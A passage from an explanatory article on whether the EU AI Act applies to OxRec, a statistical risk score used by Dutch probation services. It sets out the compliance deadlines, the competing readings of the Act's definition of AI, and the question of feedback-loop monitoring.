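These duties will not apply to uses such as hiring and criminal justice until 2 December 2027. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed them, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Systems already in use can have longer to comply. *Risicovol algoritmegebruik*, which predates the amendment, gives 2 August 2030 as the deadline for OxRec to meet most of the requirements.

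The probation services argue that the Act doesn't cover OxRec because it doesn't keep learning after release. The inspectorate correctly replies that, under the Act's definition, an AI system "may" adapt after release but doesn't have to. It considers OxRec to be AI because a computer derived the weights from records with known outcomes.

Bijlsma, Bex and colleagues (2026), in *Wat valt onder de AI-verordening?*, find this argument plausible but not conclusive. OxRec uses a statistical method from the 1970s in which people choose the inputs and how to combine them, and the computer estimates only the weights. More complex models also learn how to combine the inputs. But some simple spam filters estimate weights in much the same way as OxRec, and most people call those machine learning. The European Commission's guidelines favour a broad reading, but they aren't binding.

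A broad reading of the Act's definition of AI could cover even ordinary statistics in medicine, education and finance, while a narrow one could exempt scores that affect people's liberty, a use the Act classes as high-risk. The Dutch services use three North American scores for men accused or convicted of sex offences. The inspectorate considers these scores outside the Act because people devised their rules, but Bijlsma and colleagues doubt this, since the scores also rest on statistical research. The EU's Court of Justice will have to settle what the definition covers.

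Even if the court decides that the Act covers OxRec, the clause on feedback loops would probably not apply, because OxRec doesn't learn after release. A fixed score can still be part of a loop, so the services would have to look for one under the general duty to monitor.
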